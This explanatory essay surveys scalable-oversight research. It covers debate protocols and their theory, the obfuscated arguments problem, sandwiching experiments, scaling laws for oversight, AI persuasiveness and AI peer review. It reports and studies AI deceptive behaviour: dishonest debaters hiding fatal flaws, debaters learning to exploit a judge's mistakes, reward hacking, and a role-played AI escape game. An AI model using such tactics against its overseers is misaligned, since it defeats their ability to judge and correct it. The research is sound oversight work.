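| An argument and a reply | ∃*x* ∀*y*: *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts | Σ₂P |
| Many alternating statements | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ …: *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) accepts | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the third row, the answer is yes if one debater has an argument that survives every possible reply. If the number of statements can grow as a power of the question's length, a debate between perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes the problem of finding perfect play in many board games. Computer scientists widely believe that PSPACE contains many problems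 outside NP, so a judge who hears both sides could decide questions for which no short certificate exists.

Suppose, for example, that a defender claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, with 41,538 in the lower half and 36,962 in the upper half. The true total is 78,498, so at least one of the two smaller counts must be wrong. The challenger picks the upper half, the defender splits that count the same way, and they repeat the process. After about twenty rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check small sums along the way and then test whether that number is prime.

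The judge needs to do even less if the defender writes out a whole computation in advance. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues count how many bits of a debate the judge must read. For a computation with about a million elementary steps, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the step the challenger says is wrong, and three give that step's result and its two inputs. This result also assumes all-powerful debaters.

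Irving and colleagues treat the PSPACE result as an analogy. Real debaters have limited computing power, and the challenger in the prime example must identify which half contains the error. The program *H* follows its rules perfectly, while people tend to reject sound arguments for conclusions they already disbelieve. Training may also fail to produce perfect play. Two honest debaters might lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then one could start lying and win for a while.

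### A debate about the probe

Suppose the invented probe paper has the data leak described earlier, with 4,000 answers in the training set and 1,000 in the test set.

The defender claims that the probe scored 96% on questions it hadn't seen in training. The challenger objects that every test answer has a close copy in the training data. Checking this by hand could mean comparing four million pairs of test and training answers. But the defender needs only one exception to refute it, and offers test answer 612, a false statement about the capital of Australia. The challenger produces training answer 2,904, in which the model gives the same false answer to the same question after a slightly reworded instruction. The judge compares the two answers and rules for the challenger.

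The comparison of these two answers is a leaf, the end of one branch of the argument, where a claim is simple enough for the judge to check directly. It is evidence about the other 999 test answers only because the defender would have named one without a copy if it could have found one. If the defender had been careless, the comparison would have been much weaker evidence.

The judge needed to understand why a copy matters, but didn't need to read the code or know that leaks are common. If the judge hadn't understood the problem with a copy, the challenger would also have had to argue that point, for instance by showing that a probe could score 96% just by memorising the training answers.

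The ruling shows that the 96% is poor evidence, but the probe might still work. The agent could fix the split, get 94% and defend the new result. If the challenger had overlooked the leak, the defender could have won with the original paper.

### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Sometimes a challenger knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. It found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. It called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no fix.

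*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates the problem with a large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters know the number isn't prime, because a quick test can show this without finding either factor. The defender still claims that it is prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of those ten claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which neither debater can do in a reasonable time. The challenger has to guess which claim is false, and the defender then divides that range into ten again. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is one in 100,000. After a wrong guess, every later claim about that range is true, and the judge rules for the defender.

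The judge can't solve this by siding with a challenger who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a challenger could say that about any sound argument. In this example the judge could run the quick test, but most research questions have no such test.

Amplification has the same problem. Ten copies of a model could each search a different range for a factor of a number, find none, and honestly report that there probably isn't one in that range. Nine would be right, but the tenth would have missed a factor, and a person who combined the reports would wrongly conclude that the number was prime.

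A dishonest debater might similarly argue that the probe will work on the next model, citing 200 measurements of how models change as they grow. Both debaters might have good reason to doubt the conclusion without being able to tell which measurement was misleading.

### Making the honest side's task manageable

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one can use exponentially many. The defender writes out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger can then point to a faulty step, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is.

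These protocols also work when the computation involves chance. The 2018 halving method fails there because a dishonest debater could choose a plausible random outcome at every step and still reach an extremely unlikely result.

But the complete argument may be very long. For a large change to a program, the defender would have to document why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of the argument that people can judge may be too long for the AI to write, even if the AI's own reasoning was short.

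Prover-estimator debate avoids writing out the whole argument. A prover divides its claim into a few subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses which subclaim to examine next and labels its probability too high or too low. It earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, but only if it gets the direction right. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces the estimator's probability.

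The estimator doesn't have to find the mistake. In the factoring example, it can rate the claim as a whole false and give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. To earn much, the prover would have to pick a range where this estimate is badly wrong, but it can't find the factor either. The range it picks will probably contain no factor, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover also divides that range into ten, the error in the next round is about one point.

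This protection has a cost. An estimator can also assign low probabilities to the parts of a true argument, and some true arguments can't survive that. The protocol therefore needs the prover's argument to be stable. Suppose the chance that any given subanswer is wrong is at most *ε*. An argument is *ρ*-stable if

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ *ρε*

for every *ε*, even if the errors tend to occur together. A small *ρ* means that minor mistakes in the evidence rarely change the conclusion. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug say it works and the majority decides, *ρ* is 4. If only 50 out of 99 say so, *ρ* is 50, because one bad study could reverse the verdict. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a *ρ* of 100.

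The main theorem gives a guarantee to each side in a debate with *d* rounds. If the prover can answer all the subquestions and has a stable way to divide the problem, it can be honest and expect a payoff of at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on nearly every question, whatever the estimator does. For any strategy the prover might use, there is also an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most

P(the prover's answer is correct) / *ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ + *η*

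where *η* is an error term that the estimator can shrink by doing more computation. When *η* is small enough, the prover does best by answering correctly. The second guarantee doesn't require stability, so an unstable true argument may lose, but a dishonest prover gains nothing by making its argument unstable.

The estimator's workload limits how finely the prover can divide a claim. It includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. The factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one requires the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and developers would have to hope that training produces something similar. The guarantee against dishonest provers is an average over many questions, so the judge could still be misled on the one that matters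 to a safety team.

An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error and are now co-authors on the July 2026 version.

### Fewer checks, and perhaps one debater

The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen have since designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that used a statistical assumption in a social science project. They suppose the assumption is justified if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. The defender says two-thirds of them do.

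If the assumption isn't justified, at most half of the papers are correct and support it, so the defender has wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers. A challenger who picks one of the defender's supporting papers at random will therefore find a false claim with a probability of at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

If the defender had claimed only 50 papers out of 99, the challenger might have had to check all 50. The protocol lets the challenger win by showing that the argument is this sensitive.

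Each supporting paper can rest on further claims of the same kind. With three such levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 debates catch it about 99% of the time. If every claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 claims at the lowest level.

The new guarantee holds for every question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover's, which Li and colleagues expect to make training harder. They also prove that no protocol can need substantially fewer checks if it uses only people's verdicts and makes no assumptions about how people reach them.

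The challenger in this protocol samples claims according to a formula, without knowing where the lie is, so it is less clear why the judge needs a second AI. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves, in a related model, that when an honest opponent needs only limited computation, a debate reduces to an argument by a single prover with the same guarantees.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater because debate assumes that the two models are equally able, that one of them is truthful and that both have the right incentives. They design single-prover protocols for cases where the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgements changed. If the conclusion could withstand changes to 1% of the judgements, one protocol would need on the order of 100 human judgements, however many the full argument involved. Earlier work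 by other researchers had shown that no single-prover method can limit the number of human judgements in this way for every argument. When a conclusion depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to verify them all.

Judgements in research are often uncertain, so it makes sense to distrust a conclusion that depends on every one of them being right. But a single leak between the data splits can invalidate the probe paper, even if its other steps are sound. The paper's defender would have to support the conclusion with separate experiments, ideally using different code to split the data.

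### The judge still has to decide the leaves

Most of these theorems model human judgement as an oracle that answers any sufficiently small question, and assume its answers are correct. They show how a protocol can reach the conclusion that the judge would reach by working through the full argument. If the judge would get a step wrong, the protocol can reproduce that mistake.

A judge who rarely makes mistakes can still be led to reject a sound argument. Suppose the argument has 1,000 leaves, all of which must be true, and the judge would wrongly reject ten of them. A challenger that picked a leaf at random would pick one of those ten 1% of the time, but a challenger that had learned the judge's weaknesses could choose one deliberately. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, but that wouldn't correct mistakes that most of the judges share.

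A judge can sometimes decide a leaf without knowing the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters agree that one unfamiliar object has a certain relation to another, and that only one object can have that relation. The judge can conclude that the first object is unique without knowing what either object is. But Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise, and that questions requiring such reasoning are hard to debate. Li and colleagues' example has leaves of this sort, because somebody must decide whether a published paper is correct, and experts can disagree about that, as some did at NeurIPS.

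The debate about the probe could end at leaves that require quite different knowledge. Almost anyone can see that two answers about the capital of Australia are copies. Someone who has fitted probes can better judge whether a control experiment rules out the possibility that the probe detects only the instruction to lie. If the disagreement comes down to whether a false answer given on instruction counts as a lie, the leaf is fuzzy. A laboratory could send each leaf to a suitable judge, but someone would first have to recognise what kind of question it was.

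It is unclear who could say whether the probe would catch lies that a more capable model chose to tell. The safety team has no examples of such lies to test it on, and Irving and colleagues note that debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. They would have the judge reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the question can't be settled. That answer would be useful to the safety team, but the judge would have to know enough to tell whether nobody can settle the question yet or these two debaters have just failed to.

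## Has AI assistance helped non-experts judge correctly?

Testing whether AI help makes judges more accurate requires judges who would often be wrong without it and a way to learn afterwards who was right. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a type of experiment that provides both. She called it sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less able group must use the model to reach the verdicts the more able group would give. In one of her examples, people who can't program try to get a coding model to perform as well as it would if expert software engineers had trained it on their feedback. In another, the overseers of a translation model are fluent in only one of the two languages.

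The experts supply the ground truth. Without them, the non-experts might agree with one another and be happy with the model, and nobody would know whether they were right. The non-experts also have to be bad enough at the task on their own, or their success wouldn't show whether the help worked. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts must stay out of the process until the end, because a laboratory overseeing a system better than every expert would have nobody to ask. She thought methods that had worked in several subjects, for people of different abilities, would probably keep working when models became slightly better than the best humans. Sandwiching can't test this prediction, because nobody could supply the ground truth for such models.

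Another commenter on Cotra's post suggested that an easy way to find non-experts is to take people who could do the task and give them too little time or withhold some of the facts. Many later experiments did this, which limits what we can learn from them about judging research.

### Questioning an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version of sandwiching in 2022. They used the timed reading questions described earlier and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions up to professional level. For each task, five people answered 100 questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes, then 100 different questions alone and without web search. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

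| Share of questions answered correctly | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people's combined answers, with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. The exam questions are the more relevant half for judging research, because participants lacked the knowledge to answer them, not just the time. Some of their 18-point gain may have come simply from having something to consult, since they had no reference material when they worked alone.

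The participants learned to trust the model's facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They often asked about each possible answer separately, restarting the conversation in between, to see whether the model contradicted itself. But they saw the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which tactics worked. A safety team wouldn't have that feedback. The table also leaves out one person from each group of five, whose unaided scores of 84% and 89% were too high to count as non-expert in the experiment. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help.

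The help increased people's confidence more than their accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the four people's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted plausible false claims because they didn't know enough to check them. The researchers concluded that the method wasn't good enough for high-stakes use.

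### Critics that invent bugs

In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code. The researchers knew where many of the bugs were because people had inserted them deliberately. The critic caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

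This result is encouraging for laboratories whose reviewers have too much code to read. However, the reviewers in the study could already program, so they could check whether a reported bug was real, which a judge who can't read code couldn't do.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In the first experiments with debate, short debates about a collection of stories didn't improve judges' accuracy, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters read a story from the same collection and argue about it before a judge who couldn't see it. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in a condition called consultancy. In consultancy, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The expert's assigned answer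 is wrong half the time.

Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters in 2024. Human judges who read the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate, as supporters of debate would hope.

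Zachary Kenton and colleagues then tried a wider range of tasks in 2024, using only AI judges. Debate usually beat consultancy. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was a weaker model, debate didn't consistently help. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues, which found that for debate to help, debaters also have to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

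A judge who lacks information is in a different position from one who lacks skill. In the story experiments, debaters could quote the hidden text, and the software confirmed the quotations were genuine. An ordinary reader could then decide the question, because understanding a few sentences of a short story takes no special training.

The main objection to using these results as evidence about research is that hiding a story from literate adults doesn't test whether debaters can teach a judge a technical subject. The head of the safety team can open the probe paper, its code and its logs. But a genuine quotation from the code won't help much if the head doesn't know why near-copies in the test data matter. The debaters would have to teach the head enough machine learning to follow the dispute.

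The hidden-text experiments give fairly good reason to think debate would help with the volume gap, at least if the important evidence can be quoted briefly. A competent reviewer with an hour to spend on 10,000 pages of an agent's logs is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. One AI could quote the entry where the agent dropped a control experiment, another could quote the entry explaining why, and the reviewer would be able to evaluate both.

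### Compared with what?

Debate's success also depends partly on what it is compared with. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that consultancy is too easy to beat. Experimenters assign half of the consultants the wrong answer, so a judge who believed every consultant would be right only half the time. A judge who hears both sides does better, but this doesn't show that debate is better than some other way of supervising a model.

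They also think the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an AI can choose which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of grade-school maths problems, so this judge would be over 90% accurate without overseeing anything. If the AI began to make mistakes or lie, the judge would accept those answers too.

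The three researchers therefore measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. They call this the agent score difference:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after hearing the AI argue for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer after hearing the AI argue for that one. If *p*(true) is 0.8 and *p*(false) is 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. For the judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. The measure suits a method meant for training, since a model that learns from the judge's verdicts will learn to be truthful only if truthful arguments score higher than false ones.

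In a small demonstration on 100 grade-school maths problems, the AI debaters had a calculator and the judge, GPT-4o mini, did not. Debate gave truthful arguments a bigger advantage than any other method the researchers tried. Consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone, apparently because the consultant could manipulate the judge in conversation. Nobody has shown that people judging research would behave like a small language model judging arithmetic, and the advantage given to truthful arguments can only be measured on questions whose answers the experimenters know. But it would be a good measure to use in a study with human judges.

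### How quickly oversight fails as the gap grows

Most experiments use one or two pairings of judge and debater, so they can't show what happens as the stronger side improves. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had many language models play against each other in four games, with one side overseeing and the other trying to get past it. They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is

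P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. A model's rating in a game can differ from its general ability, which the researchers measured by its score in Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. They estimated how ratings in each game rise with general ability. They then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still, and so on, with every step having to succeed.

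With a total gap of 400 points in general ability, and the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden faults in code and 9.4% for a role-played attempt by an AI to escape. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) mentions that debate had the highest rate of the four, which makes debate sound better than it is. Random play almost never wins the other three games, but a judge who picks a side in a debate by tossing a coin is right half the time, so the debate judge at this gap did hardly better than guessing.

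The results for a single debate were more hopeful. On a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters weren't much better at persuading judges of a wrong answer. If that pattern holds, improving the judge is worthwhile even when the debaters are improving too. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, though, more capable models were hardly better at judging or debating. All the debaters and judges were language models, so the results don't show how much more capable than a human judge a laboratory's agents can safely be.

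### Human judges on technical questions

Carro and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of judging research. They recruited 507 people online and asked them about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, without hiding any text from them. For example, a participant might be asked whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the second answer, which is wrong. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

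Some participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. Other participants questioned a single AI consultant.

| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 51% | 49% |
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 51% | 58% |
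| Read a debate, counted by majority vote | 43% | 63% |
| Read a debate, votes weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The improvement in the second row is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but 58% is not a high score when there are two possible answers. The percentages fit 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards. If the debate had only made people doubt their answers and guess again, their score would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. It is hard to rule this out from such a small group alone. The final nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be chance.

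A larger pool, which also included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, provides better evidence. After reading a debate, 61% of them were right, which is harder to explain by guessing. Confident judgements were also more often right. Three-quarters of those made with at least 85% confidence were correct, though only 28% of all judgements were that confident.

The two rows on voting come from combining these people's answers, so they aren't separate experiments. They suggest that a laboratory could do better by asking several judges and counting their votes, unless most of the judges make the same mistake. Accuracy did not improve in the groups that discussed the question after reading a debate, going from 63% to 62%.

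Weaker AI models gained less than people did. In the trials where the researchers gave the models no starting belief, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. A laboratory therefore shouldn't assume that debates that help its staff will also help a small model used in their place.

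Even in this study, the task was quite different from judging research. The participants did lack knowledge, and debate seems to have helped them, but they were choosing between two statements about established facts. A reviewer of the probe paper has to decide whether an experiment supports its conclusion, without being given two statements to choose from.

A sandwiching study on judging research would also need suitable experts to check the non-experts' answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a hard research question into smaller ones can still leave some that experts disagree about, such as how much an experiment on one model shows about another. They think splitting is useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole. But if experts disagree about a piece, there is no agreed answer to mark the non-experts against. The NeurIPS committees disagreed often enough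 to suggest that this would be a common problem.

An easier first test would use flaws that experts do agree on. Researchers could collect papers with a confirmed fatal mistake, along with sound papers on similar subjects, and give them to programmers who have never worked in the field. Some would read the papers alone, some with an AI critic and some with a debate. The researchers would then count the flaws each group caught and the sound papers it wrongly rejected. None of the experiments described here did this.

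### Can a judge resist a persuasive AI?

Debate relies on judges rewarding the better case, so it matters how easily an AI can sway them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In each conversation, a debater or an AI system exchanged messages with a member of the public, typically for about 14 minutes, to persuade them of a position on UK policy. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it by 12.9.

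The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they were still about four points behind. The gap closed only when the researchers limited an AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. Without the limit, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limit. The total number of claims a group of persuaders made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

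Listeners mostly couldn't tell which claims were accurate. The number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Most of the effect on people's opinions had faded when the researchers asked them again five to ten months later, but that helps a safety team little if its judge has to decide at the end of the conversation.

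These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate. They don't show that a false case would beat a true one if equally able AI systems argued both. Khan's results, in which more persuasive debaters led to more accurate judges, suggest the opposite for questions that a quotation can settle. Hackenburg and colleagues also used political questions with no agreed right answer, so their main result can't show whether the AI led people towards or away from the truth.

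The study suggests that a laboratory shouldn't let its judge hear only from the AI that wrote the paper. Adding a human expert as the opponent might not be enough, at least in a written exchange with no limit on length. A length limit may matter more than the original debate proposal suggests, because an AI that makes 37 claims in a few minutes can leave its opponent with many unanswered. Goldman's novice, who can't judge the claims, might count the unanswered ones against the opponent. Carro and colleagues limited turns to 100 words mainly to keep people's attention, but the limit would also have given each side a better chance to reply.

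### From experiments to use

Critique is probably the form of AI assistance closest to everyday use. When OpenAI published its work on code critics in 2024, it said it was starting to give the people who label its training data assistance from similar models. The announcement didn't show how much more accurate their labels became in practice.

None of the debate papers described here reports a laboratory using debate to train a released model or to decide whether to believe a piece of research, but researchers have begun to test debate in training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, training debaters to argue before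 a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

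## Can AI reviewers replace expert reviewers?

In critique and debate, a person still makes the final judgment. A laboratory with more papers than people competent to review them might want an AI system to write the whole review, and perhaps to make the final judgment too. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems can do this comes from conferences and journals, which are also short of reviewers.

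### How an AI review system works

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference whose submissions had doubled in a year to more than 30,000. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026) generated an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The AI reviews were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared beside at least two human reviews. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid as a sponsor.

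Simply asking a model to review a paper gives poor results, so the team split the job into stages. Software first converted the PDF into text. The model then examined the paper five times, once each for its framing of the problem (the "story"), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to check evaluations and correctness, and search the web to judge significance. It combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft for claims that it couldn't support or that contradicted the paper, and revised it. A final automated check looked for problems such as a review that revealed the authors' names, and a person inspected the results.

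To test the system, the team had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. Another model judged whether each review had found the planted error.

| Kind of planted error | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

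The stages clearly helped, but the stage that looked only at significance found 53% of the significance errors, so the system lost some good objections when it combined its findings. No human reviewers took the test, and it did not penalize unfounded objections.

The team also surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs, and received 5,834 responses, about a third of them concerning AI reviews. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest differences were in finding technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61) and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54). But respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were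 poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Respondents also often complained about nitpicking and excessive length.

The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper. The AI review may often have confirmed what they already thought, or they may not have trusted it.

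Casual use of AI seems to work less well than this system, which a team had designed and tested. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) describes a study in which the editors of *Organization Science* used an AI detector and found signs of AI in more than 30% of the journal's reviews. Those reviews were harder to read and focused more on theory and less on data.

### A claim that AI reviews are now better

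Biswas and colleagues present AI reviews as a complement to human ones. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, go much further. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service at their Harvard institute that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. Experts in the field choose the reviewers. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they received as high or very high quality. The study used 134 rapidPeer reviews of 124 papers from 2019 to 2026, including statistical, mathematical and purely qualitative work.

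Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews, both overall and on topics such as methods, theory and sources. It first decided which topics applied to each paper, so that a review wouldn't be marked down for not discussing figures if the paper had none.

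According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review overall in every pair of AI and human reviews. Three former journal editors compared ten randomly chosen pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews invented no sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate. King told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will have to change what it does.

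In *Is AI review better than human review?*, Heng Li (2026) objects that an AI judge may favour AI reviews because models think alike. He also argues that the editors couldn't assess a review's scientific depth without reading the paper as closely as its authors or reviewers had.

King and Worthington anticipated Li's first objection. They used a judge from a different developer, rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to see whether GPT-5.5 simply preferred the AI's prose, and brought in the editors. The rewriting is a test to separate form from substance, though Musgrave complains in *The Machine Starts* that the study has none. But it can't rule out that Claude and GPT-5.5 have learned similar ideas of what makes a good criticism, in which case GPT-5.5 would prefer Claude's points however they were worded. The editors are the better safeguard, but there were only three and they saw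 only ten pairs.

Li's other objection is harder to answer. The overall ranking relied on the reviews alone, so a judge could tell whether a criticism was specific and well argued, but not whether it was the one that mattered. King and Worthington separately checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, which can expose false statements in a review but not flaws the review missed. Nobody had an independent list of what was wrong with each paper, so we can't tell from the study how often the AI or the humans overlooked a fatal mistake.

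The task also suited AI models, which don't tire. rapidPeer asks for comprehensive, constructive comments of at least a page and a half, and tells reviewers not to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. Such reviews are meant to advise the author. A safety team deciding whether to believe a paper needs a reviewer who can find the one flaw that invalidates it, even if the rest of the review is short.

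### Judges who know the papers

Li puts more weight on studies in which authors or reviewers judge the reviews. He cites Lemberger and colleagues (2026), who found that authors rated human reviews better except for clarity and politeness. He concludes that AI reviews generally rate worse than human ones in such studies, though the AAAI survey is a large exception. The two journal comparisons that King and Worthington cite also had conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

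Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, explain some of this disagreement by judging individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. They recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers in their own subfields, all from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct, significant, and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

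| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human but fewer trivial points. They may have made fewer trivial points partly because they were limited to five criticisms per paper, whereas the human reviewers had no limit and averaged nearly nine. The scientists gave top marks on all three criteria to 544 criticisms from the best humans and 259 from GPT-5.2. These totals count a criticism twice if two scientists rated it. An author would therefore have received about twice as many fully useful points from the best human as from GPT-5.2, along with more points that were not fully useful.

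The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and, for three-quarters of the papers, the code. One noticed that a chemistry program had no safeguard against a known numerical failure, and then reproduced the failure. Human reviewers seldom have time for such checks. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from not knowing the conventions of a subfield, losing track of material across long papers and their supplements, or treating minor issues as serious.

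### Planted errors and narrower help

Researchers can measure what reviewers miss by planting errors in papers. Li mentions a study by Brian and colleagues (2026) that did this with reports of clinical trials. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* appears to report the results of the same study. The study extends a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers read papers containing planted faults, such as a flawed method of randomizing patients. The humans found 27% of the faults. The best of 15 language models, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the worst found more than half. The best result on 58 trials published in 2026 was 99%, so the models probably weren't just remembering the old experiment.

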